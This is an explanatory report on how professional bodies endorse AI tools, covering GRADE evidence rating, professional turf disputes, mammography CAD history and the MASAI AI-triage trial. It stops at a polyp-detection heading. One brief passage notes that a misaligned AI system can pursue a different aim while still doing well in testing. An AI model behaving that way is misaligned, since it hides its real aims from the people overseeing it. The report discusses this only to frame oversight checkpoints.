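# How professional bodies decide to endorse AI systems and what evidence they require

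## Professional bodies, the forms their endorsements take and how they grade evidence

A professional body is an organisation that sets standards for a profession, gives it guidance or controls who may enter it. Examples include the American College of Radiology, state bar associations and state licensing boards for engineers. Over the past three decades, these bodies have had to decide what their members should do about software that takes over part of their work, such as marking suspicious spots on a mammogram or sorting documents for a lawsuit. Several resisted the software at first but later approved it with conditions. An endorsement is any formal act by which a professional body approves a tool or its use. Endorsements range from a paragraph of support to a certificate that a clinic needs to stay open.

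Scholars have not settled what a profession is. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, a study of the dispute between doctors and nurses over who may prescribe medicines, defines professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, trace many European professions to the nineteenth century or earlier and liken them to medieval craft guilds. Guilds protected both the quality of the work and the income of the people who did it, and a professional body that judges an AI tool has the same two interests.

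### Societies, licensing boards and regulators

A voluntary society has no legal power over its members. A radiologist can practise in the United States without joining the American College of Radiology, and the College's harshest penalty for a member is expulsion. The College has influence because hospitals copy its guidance into their own rules, insurers consult it, and expert witnesses cite it in court.

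State medical and engineering licensing boards have statutory authority to decide who may practise, investigate complaints, and suspend or revoke licences. The arrangement is less uniform in the legal profession. The American Bar Association is a voluntary society whose model conduct rules are not binding until a state adopts them. In most states, though, a lawyer must belong to the state bar, and the state's highest court makes the final decision on discipline.

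Government regulators control products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell diagnostic software and for what purpose, and it can act to remove a dangerous product from the market. It mostly does not regulate how doctors then use the product.

If a program starts missing tumours after an update, the society can withdraw its advice, and the board can discipline a doctor who relied on the program carelessly. The board usually has no authority over the software company, unless the company is itself practising the profession without a licence. Only the regulator can act against the product.

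### Six forms of endorsement

The weakest form is the position statement, a page or two in which a society's leadership sets out its view of a technology. An ethics opinion goes further by applying the profession's existing conduct rules to a new question, such as whether a lawyer may type a client's secrets into a chatbot. Most ethics opinions are advisory, but the rules they interpret are enforceable.

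A guideline panel reviews the research and recommends for or against a particular use in a particular group of people. Billing codes, by contrast, are numbers doctors use to tell insurers what service they performed. In the United States, a panel of the American Medical Association issues these codes, called CPT codes, and has its own criteria for how established a service must be to receive one.

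In accreditation, inspectors certify that a facility or programme meets a written standard. Federal law requires mammography clinics to be accredited, and the American College of Radiology is the main accrediting body. Finally, a product seal applies to one named product. Since the 1930s the American Dental Association has let makers of toothpaste and similar goods display its seal if their evidence satisfies its reviewers.

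| Form | Liability | Payment | Permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position statement | Little effect; a lawyer may cite it as a sign of professional opinion | None | None |
| Ethics opinion | Following it helps in a disciplinary case; ignoring it is risky | May limit what a member can charge | Tells members what the conduct rules allow |
| Guideline recommendation | Often serves as evidence of the standard of care | Insurers may follow it | None in law; a hospital may write it into its rules |
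| Billing code | Little effect | Lets the practitioner file a claim for the service; the insurer still decides | None |
| Accreditation | Losing it is awkward evidence in a negligence suit | Some insurers pay only accredited facilities | A condition of operating where the law says so |
| Product seal | Some evidence that the buyer chose with care | Rarely any | None, unless a law or a buyer insists on the mark |

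This ranking by force is approximate. A seal comes last because it commits the body to a named product, which the body then ought to keep monitoring. Yet most practitioners can ignore a seal unless legislators write it into law, as many American states have done with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' stamp on boilers. Billing codes probably have more influence than their place in the middle suggests, since a hospital may put off buying software that nobody will reimburse, even if a guideline recommends it.

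Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) warn in the *GRADE Handbook* that courts, insurers and review committees should never treat guideline recommendations as dictates, because even a strong recommendation based on excellent evidence will be wrong for some patients.

### How GRADE works

Guidelines also have the most explicit rules of evidence. Many panels use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the group began as an informal collaboration in 2000, and more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use the method. Bar associations have no comparable system. Their ethics opinions are arguments from rules, and the committees that write them need not review any research.

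GRADE separates how sure a panel is about a treatment's effects from how strongly it recommends the treatment. Older grading systems tended to combine these judgements. In one form of advanced lung cancer, for example, high-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months but causes considerable side effects. A panel can be confident in these findings and still make only a weak recommendation, because some patients would not accept the side effects for a few more months of life.

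The procedure starts with a question that specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) also has panels refine the question where effects might differ between groups of patients. A diagnostic test counts as an intervention because using it has consequences for the person tested. A panel assessing software that reads scans therefore considers both its accuracy and whether patients end up better off when their doctors use it.

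Next the panel lists the outcomes that matter to patients, including harms, and may score each from 1 to 9. Outcomes scored 7 or above are critical, those from 4 to 6 are important but not critical, and the rest usually play no part in the decision. The panel first ranks the outcomes before it reviews the evidence and can revise the ranking afterwards. If no study measured a chosen outcome, its row stays in the evidence table but is left empty, so readers can see where research is missing.

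Then the panel rates its certainty for each outcome separately, across all the studies that bear on it. There are four levels. "High" means the panel is very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is likely to be substantially different; "moderate" and "low" lie between. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low, as *Core GRADE 4* (2025) sets out. Five problems can pull the rating down:

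- flaws in the conduct of the studies (risk of bias)
- results that disagree with one another (inconsistency)
- studies that answer a somewhat different question from the panel's (indirectness)
- too few patients or events (imprecision)
- signs that unfavourable studies never reached print (publication bias)

Three features can raise the rating, mostly for non-randomised studies. The first is a large effect. A risk that is more than doubled or cut by more than half can add one level, and a fivefold change can add two. The second is a steady relation between dose and response. The third is a finding that emerged even though the likely biases all worked against it.

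Publication bias deserves more attention than its place at the end of the list suggests. Schünemann and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials submitted to the FDA. Of the 38 trials the agency judged positive, 37 were published, compared with 14 of the 36 it judged negative. *Core GRADE 4* tells panels to be suspicious of a body of small, industry-funded studies. The early evidence for a new AI product will often fit that description, since its maker is usually the first to test it.

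The overall certainty rating can be no higher than the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with a preventive antibiotic regimen for patients on ventilators. Good trials show fewer infections, but the evidence on whether the regimen leads to resistant bacteria is poor. The overall certainty is low if the panel calls resistance critical and high if it calls resistance merely important, so the same studies can receive either rating depending on the panel's judgement. The panel may stop treating an outcome as critical when no value of that outcome could change the decision.

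### When the evidence is about the wrong outcome

A surrogate outcome is an easily measured result used in place of the one that matters. Researchers use surrogates when the real outcome is rare or takes years to appear, as is usual in cancer screening.

In an invented example, a program marks small nodules on chest scans. Six large randomised trials consistently show that doctors find 30 nodules per 100 patients with it and 20 without it, and certainty about that result is high. The panel, however, has named death from lung cancer as its critical outcome. No trial ran longer than a year, and together they recorded nine such deaths, five with the program and four without. The panel therefore has to use the nodule count as indirect evidence about deaths. Its certainty rating for deaths starts at "high" because the trials were randomised. The rating drops two levels for indirectness, because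 many small nodules never become dangerous and finding more of them may not save any lives. It drops another level for imprecision, because nine deaths are compatible with a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. The final rating is "very low", which means that the program may well save lives but the trials give the panel almost no basis for judging whether it does.

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a real review of two procedures for a narrowed heart valve. Patients care about symptoms of heart failure years later, but the six randomised trials, with 458 patients, measured the area of the valve opening at 30 months. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence down one level each for indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency, which left it at very low. How far to rate down for a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about, depends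 on how closely it tracks that outcome. For bone fractures in kidney patients, reviewers may rate down two levels for blood measures of calcium and phosphate, but only one for bone density, which is a better predictor. Guyatt and colleagues consider surrogates the most likely reason to rate down for indirectness, because later trials that measured what patients care about have so often had disappointing results.

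The same paper notes that when a device changes, trials of the old version become indirect evidence about the new one. Panels writing guidelines on diabetes technology have had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete glucose monitors and including them as lower-certainty evidence. A panel assessing an AI product that its maker updates several times a year would almost always face this choice.

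### From certainty to a recommendation

Once the evidence has been rated, the panel weighs benefits against harms and burdens, taking into account what patients value. It may also consider cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. It then issues a strong or conditional (also called weak) recommendation for or against a course of action. According to Guyatt's *Going from evidence to recommendations*, a strong recommendation means that most informed patients would choose the recommended course, while a conditional one means that choices will vary with patients' values. Hospitals and insurers can use a strong recommendation to measure doctors' performance, but when a recommendation is conditional, the doctor should discuss the choice with each patient.

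Low-certainty evidence nearly always leads to a conditional recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) allows exceptions only in special circumstances. A panel can also recommend a promising intervention for use in research only, if further study is likely to resolve the uncertainty and is worth its cost. This option seems underrated for new AI tools, because it lets a body avoid both premature approval and a refusal that discourages the trials it wants.

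GRADE does not ensure that two panels will reach the same answer. Schünemann and colleagues describe two groups that used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a costlier drug that also prevents clots. The group concerned with stroke recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the group concerned with diseased leg arteries recommended aspirin because it put a high value on saving money. Both had followed the method, and a reader could see exactly where their judgements differed, which is GRADE's main merit.

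Judgement also enters through a criterion in GRADE's decision framework, which is whether an option is acceptable to "key stakeholders". The explanation of this criterion includes people who object to how benefits and costs are distributed. Clinicians are stakeholders, and a panel described by Foroutan, Sultan and colleagues in *Challenges with developing trustworthy, living clinical practice guidelines on artificial intelligence technologies* considered their expected reluctance when it suggested against polyp-finding software in colonoscopy. Such reluctance can reflect sound clinical sense, but also clinicians' interest in keeping work they stand to lose.

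### Professions as competitors

The standard account of that second possibility is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Earlier scholars had mostly studied one profession at a time, but Abbott treated professions as a system in which each competes with its neighbours for jurisdiction, an accepted claim to handle a certain kind of problem. The claim rests on abstract knowledge, which members use to classify a problem, reason about it and act on it, and which they can extend to new problems. They press the claim before the public, in law and among other professions.

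New technology unsettles these claims, and the resulting disputes can end in several ways. One group may take over all the disputed work, as psychotherapists took over much of the clergy's work with troubled people. Two groups may divide the work by type of client or task, as lawyers and accountants have. Or one group may work under the other's authority. According to Abbott's history of librarians, as described in a review of the book also titled *The system of professions*, librarians codified cataloguing so thoroughly that it became clerical work within their own profession.

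A profession can benefit from losing a task in that way. Abbott wrote of "dangerously routine work", which professionals are wise to pass to assistants so that the work they keep still looks like expertise. The most important option for AI is therefore for a profession to give up the task but keep supervising it. Engineering has a legal version of this arrangement, the rule of responsible charge, which requires a licensed engineer to direct and answer for work issued under the engineer's seal.

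Before radiotherapy, staff outline the healthy organs near a tumour on up to a hundred image slices, so that the beam can spare them. AI tools now draft these outlines. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 radiographers, dosimetrists, clinical scientists and oncologists at five English cancer centres and found support for the tools in every group. One oncologist said the department could no longer do without the software. The researchers attribute this support to a partial discard, in which staff handed over the tedious drawing but kept the checking, and the oncologist still approves every outline and the treatment plan. All five were leading centres with at least a year's experience of the tools, so the sample probably leans towards places where things had gone well. Radiologists in an earlier study that Baeza and colleagues cite saw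 diagnostic AI as an antagonist that intruded on their role. Even with the likely bias in the sample, the contrast is informative, because diagnosis is the part of the job a radiologist would least like to hand over.

Supervision can protect patients or mainly serve the supervising profession's interests, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* shows that the term "nurse prescribing" covers very different arrangements, which affect which profession controls the prescription. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, compared 31 European health systems and gave a low score to transfers of work in which the original profession kept a supervising position, which they regarded as incomplete.

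Abbott's theory is a limited guide to particular cases. Schönfelder and Nilsen point out that it has no testable parameters, and the review of the book concludes that it can show where a contest will break out but not who will win. Attributing every objection to self-interest is also too easy, since a profession protecting its own work may still be right about the evidence. A fairer test is whether a body requires as much evidence for a tool that makes its members faster as for one that would replace them.

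### What an alignment checkpoint would need

An AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations nobody tested. A misaligned system pursues a different aim, but may still do well in testing if that aim happens to produce the same results there. An alignment checkpoint is a stage where someone must show that a system behaves as intended before it is used more or given more autonomy, and where someone can stop it if it does not.

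Proposals for outside scrutiny of AI developers ask for much the same things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns safety and security practices at leading AI companies, calls for independent and expert auditors, deep access to information, and assurance that continues over time. It also takes up the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor. For endorsements by professional bodies, five requirements seem the right ones to apply:

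1. Relevant tests. The tests have to measure the behaviour that matters, under the conditions in which people will use the system. A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome, and a panel should mark it down as it would a nodule count.
2. Independent judges. Whoever decides should not gain or lose by the answer. This rules out the vendor, and if Abbott is right it also casts some doubt on a profession whose work the system would take.
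3. Power to stop. Somebody must be able to halt the system's use, or block its next step towards autonomy, when it fails. Advice that hospitals and firms can ignore does not meet this requirement.
4. Rechecking after changes. A new version, a new group of users or a gradual fall in performance (drift) should each trigger fresh tests, because the old results no longer describe the system in use.
5. Coverage. The checkpoint has to reach the systems people actually use. A careful review of one specialist product does little good if the same professionals spend their day with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody submitted for review.

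## Reading mammograms: from computer-aided detection to AI triage

Mammography has the longest record of a profession dealing with software that does part of its work. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to judge. It spread through clinics in the United States in the 2000s after Congress made Medicare pay for it, but large studies later found no gain in accuracy. European screening programmes are now deciding whether newer AI systems can take over some of the reading, and three bodies have given them different advice.

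### How Congress came to pay for CAD

The FDA approved the first CAD system for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. A clinic scanned the film into a computer, and the software marked dense masses and clusters of tiny calcium deposits. The radiologist was supposed to read the films unaided, then reconsider them with the marks. The marks could raise new suspicions, but the radiologist was never supposed to drop an existing suspicion because the software hadn't marked the area.

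Early results looked good. In 2001 Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported on 12,860 screening mammograms that radiologists at one Texas centre had read first without CAD and then with it. With CAD, the radiologists found 49 cancers instead of 41, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But the design favoured the software. Radiologists who know they will check the images again with CAD may take less care over the first reading, and the study had no comparison group of women whose radiologists worked without CAD.

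By then Congress had already settled how to pay for CAD. In 2000 members of both houses introduced bills to set payments for CAD at 150% of the rate for film-based screening. The American College of Radiology opposed the bills, but equipment makers and an advocacy group supported them, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*. AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* reports the College's complaint that the legislation would serve vendors rather than patients and tie screening to the purchase of technology. At the time ImageChecker was the only CAD system with FDA approval for breast imaging, so a separate payment for CAD was in effect a payment for one company's product.

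Congress passed a version of the proposal in December 2000. Under the law, Medicare paid clinics an extra $15 for converting a film to digital form and analysing it with CAD, according to AAPC's *Radiology Coding Alert*. Medicare added a billing code for the service in January 2002.

The College had its own financial grievance. Congress set the Medicare fee for ordinary screening mammograms, and that fee had lagged far behind. The College had been trying to move the fee onto Medicare's general scale for doctors' services but gave up that summer, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *ACR leaves mammography fee decisions up to Congress* (2000). The December law raised payments only for new technology, and the College and other associations said they were disappointed that standard mammography got no increase. The law did move screening fees onto the general scale, which AuntMinnie's *Harkin will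 introduce bill to raise screening mammography payments* called a possible silver lining. In early 2001, leaders of the College, the Society of Breast Imaging and the American College of Surgeons met breast cancer advocacy groups in Washington and briefed key members of Congress, according to *The economics of breast imaging*.

The radiology societies lobbied hard over payment for mammography as a whole. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they asked for the CAD money, and the largest of them, the College, opposed the bill that provided it. The College's objection was partly self-interested and turned out to be largely right, but it had little effect on its own members, who could still bill for CAD under the law.

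Among Medicare patients in one large study, the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. By 2008 the share was about three-quarters, according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), an analysis of national Medicare claims. Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, who led much of the research on CAD, told Health Imaging's *AIM* that its use "skyrocketed after Congress mandated coverage".

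### CAD in ordinary practice

Fenton and colleagues published the first large test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, nine years after the FDA's approval. They followed 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, with 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during that time, which allowed a comparison of their results before and after:

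| Measure at the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.4% | 84.0% (difference not significant) |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 (difference not significant) |

Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The three-percentage-point fall in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 mammograms, because nearly all women who attend screening are healthy. The facilities also found one extra cancer per 20,000 mammograms, but chance could easily explain that difference.

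In 2011 Fenton's group published a larger study that addressed two possible objections to the earlier one, that seven facilities were too few and that their radiologists were still learning to use CAD. It covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD and used it for over two years on average. Specificity was again lower with CAD. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same, and the invasive cancers found with CAD were neither smaller nor at an earlier stage.

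The group's third study, in 2013, was more favorable to CAD. It used Medicare records for 163,099 women aged 67 and over. Women screened with CAD had more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that often never becomes dangerous, and the same number of invasive cancers. Their invasive cancers were somewhat more likely to be at an early stage. But healthy women screened with CAD also had more follow-up imaging and biopsies.

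All these studies covered years when film was still common. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, examined only digital mammograms, which removed the objection that scanned film had held CAD back. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD were significantly less likely to catch a cancer when they used it.

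None of this research was randomised, so clinics or patients with CAD may have differed from those without it in ways the statistics did not capture. Still, four studies with different designs found roughly the same thing, probably because radiologists saw hundreds of false marks for every real cancer. Cancer appears in about one screening mammogram in 200, and the early programs put a false mark or two on a typical examination. Some radiologists would have learned to ignore the marks, and others may have treated an unmarked film as safe, which would explain the result among radiologists who worked both with and without CAD.

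Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost the United States over $400 million a year. In 2017 the American Medical Association's coding panel included CAD in the standard mammography billing codes, ending the separate fee that vendors and clinics had collected for about 15 years. The College had no way to stop these payments, and the FDA had no obvious reason to act, since the product worked as labeled.

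### Double reading

Most American radiologists read screening mammograms alone, so CAD was their only second opinion. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. If they disagree, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman. Double reading catches more cancers than single reading but takes twice as much of the radiologists' time, almost all of it spent on normal images. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* notes that many European countries are short of breast radiologists.

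Researchers had hoped that CAD could replace one of the two readers. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2008 that, in a British trial, one reader with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it caught 199. Single reading with CAD led to slightly more recalls. In a review for Sweden's health technology assessment agency, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) screened 1,049 abstracts, found only four studies good enough to include, and judged the evidence insufficient to say whether the two methods were equally accurate.

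The current systems are a different kind of software. Engineers told the old programs which features to look for, whereas the new ones learn from very large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes, and they produce a risk score for the whole examination as well as marks. The score matters because a program can use it to sort examinations. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of studies in double-reading programmes, distinguishes three arrangements:

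- Overlay: both radiologists read every mammogram and see the AI's marks. This may catch more cancers, but saves no readings.
- Second reader: one radiologist and the AI each give an opinion on every mammogram, and people settle the disagreements.
- Triage: the AI scores each mammogram first, and the score decides how many radiologists read it.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in the public screening programme of Skåne in southern Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They later excluded 19, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

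In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored every examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the scores and the suspicious findings the program had marked. A person therefore looked at every mammogram, and only people could decide to recall a woman.

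The reduction in readings follows almost directly from this rule. Transpara's makers calibrate the scores so that roughly a tenth of screening examinations fall into each category. Radiologists therefore make about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a cut of 45%, close to the 44% recorded in the trial. The reduction in hours could be smaller, because the examinations that still get two readers are the difficult ones.

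The investigators published the results in three stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the first, a safety check on 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. With all the women included, radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without (6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000), an increase of 29%. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ.

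The number of cancers found is only a surrogate outcome, because screening can also find growths that would never have harmed the woman. This is called overdiagnosis, and each case brings needless surgery and worry. Interval cancers are a better measure. These are cancers that screening did not find and that are diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to grow fast, and they include cancers that a tired or hurried reader overlooked. If single reading were missing more dangerous tumours, the number of interval cancers should rise.

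Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported this final stage in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 women), and the control group had 1.76 (about 93 women). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

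The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. The top of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just under the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The true effect could range from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The AI group had fewer of the worrying kinds, with 75 invasive interval cancers against 89 and 38 larger tumours against 48, but the investigators report these counts only descriptively.

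Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figure needs some care. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
Control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If some of those 76 were overdiagnosed, they would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. Others are presumably real cancers found one round early. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the second explanation because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since small invasive cancers can also be overdiagnosed.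 The next screening round should help settle the question, because if AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up then in the AI group.

The trial's results may also not apply to programmes whose two readers work independently. In Skåne, the second radiologist can see what the first one decided. An independent second reader may contribute more, in which case a programme would lose more by removing that reader.

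The trial also tested only one version of one product. *Performance across different versions* compared that version, 1.7, with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist sees. The next update may not be an improvement, and a programme that keeps the same cut-off after an update is no longer using the system the trial tested.

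Moving a system to new sites can cause similar problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, where it caught more cancers than the first human reader. The study also ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect any woman's care. Its scores there had shifted enough that the threshold for calling a case suspicious had to be reset.

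### Three sets of advice

The European Commission's advice comes from an expert group, which is not a professional body in the usual sense. According to the Commission's *ECIBC working groups*, the group's members are health professionals, researchers, and patients or carers, who volunteer after an open call, serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests every year. The group uses GRADE. It made its decisions on AI in February 2022 and July 2023, before the first results of MASAI, the randomised trial that now dominates the subject, were published in August 2023.

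The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* make two recommendations on AI support. They suggest double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and they suggest not replacing double reading with single reading supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. The guidelines also recommend double reading by people, the standard that AI has to match, only conditionally, based on evidence of moderate certainty.

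The group thus recommended the tool that keeps both radiologists and recommended against the one that removes a radiologist, despite the same poor rating. Caution is the more likely explanation, although this looks like a double standard on the test for self-interest suggested earlier. If AI support turns out to be useless, a programme with two readers has wasted some money and perhaps recalled more women, while a programme that has given up a reader may miss cancers. The group also included people who were not radiologists. However, its preferred option does not help a programme that cannot find enough readers.

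The European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations, written by eight specialists, appeared in *ESR Essentials* in August 2025 (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025). The specialists had MASAI's figures on detection and workload, but not yet those on interval cancers, and they gave the lack of long-term results as a reason for caution. They describe all commercial AI for breast imaging as an optional aid, which a radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report.

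In the body of the paper they go further than that summary, writing that AI in mammography screening "could be carefully recommended" and that it might at least partly replace one of two readers, though nobody yet knows the best way to use it. They say any programme that adopts it should monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers found. They would reserve strong recommendations for tools that have reached the last of the World Health Organization's four phases of evidence, which calls for continuous surveillance after a product reaches the market.

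Schiaffino and colleagues rate the evidence "moderate", where the Commission's group had rated it "very low". Much of the difference is probably due to when each rating was made and what it covered. The society rated the evidence for a statement that AI seems to improve accuracy and efficiency, which MASAI supports fairly well. A GRADE panel asks whether women end up better off, and in 2023 there was almost no direct evidence on that.

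Ten scientific societies wrote Italy's guideline, which dates from the end of 2025, and the National Screening Observatory coordinated the work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* lists among them societies of radiologists, oncologists, epidemiologists, medical physicists, pathologists and public health doctors, and the Italian Mammography Screening Group. The societies started from the European guidelines, using a procedure that lets a national panel adopt a recommendation, adapt it or add a new one.

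The Italian societies kept both of the Commission's positions, including the advice against replacing the second radiologist with AI. They added a third recommendation, that AI may be used to select which mammograms get two readers and which get one. They describe this as a first in Europe. The recommendations do not bind doctors or the regions that run screening.

The Italian guideline's two recommendations are compatible because they address different questions. Full replacement removes the second radiologist from every examination, including the most suspicious. Triage under a rule like MASAI's would also remove the second radiologist for about nine women in ten, but it keeps two radiologists for the examinations where most of the cancers are. MASAI tested triage, and no comparable trial has shown that a single reader with AI is safe for all women. The Commission's group never ruled on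 triage, so the Italian guideline adds to the European advice without contradicting it.

| | European Commission's group | European Society of Breast Imaging | Ten Italian societies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | February 2022 and July 2023 | August 2025 | End of 2025 |
| MASAI results in print | None | Cancers found, workload | Cancers found, workload |
| AI alongside two readers | Suggested | Optional | Suggested |
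| One reader for some women | Not addressed | Possible, but best method unknown | Suggested, with AI choosing |
| One reader for all women | Suggested against | No separate advice | Suggested against |

None of the three had seen published interval cancer results when it decided, and none seems to have revised its advice since they appeared. The Commission's recommendations were unchanged in July 2026, although it had set up a renewed working group in October 2025. The society's paper came out in a 2026 journal issue with its abstract unchanged, including the statement that long-term data are lacking. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare was still adapting the European guidelines in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *European breast cancer guidelines*.

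If the Commission's group assessed triage today, it would probably rate the evidence on interval cancers well above "very low", because one large randomised trial measured them directly. The group would have reason to downgrade the result for its wide confidence interval, and perhaps for the way Skåne does double reading. It would still have to infer any effect on deaths from breast cancer.

### Shortage or evidence?

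The Italian societies were also openly motivated by a shortage of radiologists. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*, Silvia Deandrea, president of the screening group, called the shortage chronic. She said many regions still could not invite all women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, partly for lack of staff, and that AI would enable them to do so.

This changes what AI should be compared with, because for a woman of 47 in such a region, the alternative to one radiologist with AI may be no invitation to screening. A region that can manage 100,000 readings a year could screen 50,000 women by double reading, or nearly 90,000 by MASAI's method, which needs 44% fewer readings per woman. Even if triage were slightly worse for each woman, the region might well find more cancers overall. A panel can legitimately make this argument under GRADE, provided it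 does so openly.

The argument depends on radiologists being the bottleneck. Clinics also need radiographers to take the images and staff to examine the women they recall. Italy invites more than 4 million women a year, but only a little over half take part, and faster reading will not do much to change that. Regions may also keep the saving without inviting more women. When an Italian panel considered tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, it made full coverage of women aged 45 to 74 a precondition. No such condition appears in press accounts of the AI guideline.

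Timing explains much of the difference between the Commission's group and the Italian societies, since two sets of MASAI results appeared between their decisions. It cannot explain why the Italian societies went further than the European Society of Breast Imaging, because they decided within a few months of each other and had much the same trial results. A shortage of radiologists alone cannot explain it either, since the European society's paper also cites excessive workload, and radiologists are scarce in many of the countries where its members work.

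The difference in responsibilities seems more important. The Italian group included people who run screening programmes and are accountable for the women they fail to invite. The society was advising individual radiologists, who are accountable for the mammograms they read, and its advice lets them choose whether to use AI. The shortage probably led the Italian societies to consider triage, and MASAI then gave them enough evidence to support it.

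Italy's main radiology society signed a guideline that takes away a large share of its members' readings, so a simple explanation based on protecting members' work does not fit. Most of those readings are of normal mammograms, and radiologists keep the recall decision, so the change resembles the partial discard that Baeza and colleagues found in radiotherapy. It probably also helps that the public programme has too few radiologists, which makes job losses unlikely. American radiologists who earn a fee for each mammogram might be less willing to accept such a guideline.

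If triage started to miss cancers, the three bodies could only change their advice. The regions and screening programmes would decide whether to switch the software off. Monitoring is therefore important. Paola Mantellini, who coordinates Italy's National Screening Observatory, told Il Sole 24 Ore that health professionals should measure the accuracy of these systems in their own settings. Recall rates and the number of cancers found are available within months, but interval cancers take two years or more to count, and the maker may have replaced the software several times by then.

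Better evidence is coming from Italy and Britain. In February 2026 the Italian Mammography Screening Group and an Italian company, Health Triage, announced a prospective study at several centres, according to I3P, a business incubator in Turin. The guideline's coordinator had asked for local testing, but the study also gives one of the bodies behind the guideline a commercial partner in the field. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader, an arrangement that both the Commission's group and the Italian societies advise against.

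## Finding polyps: three panels, the same evidence, three answers

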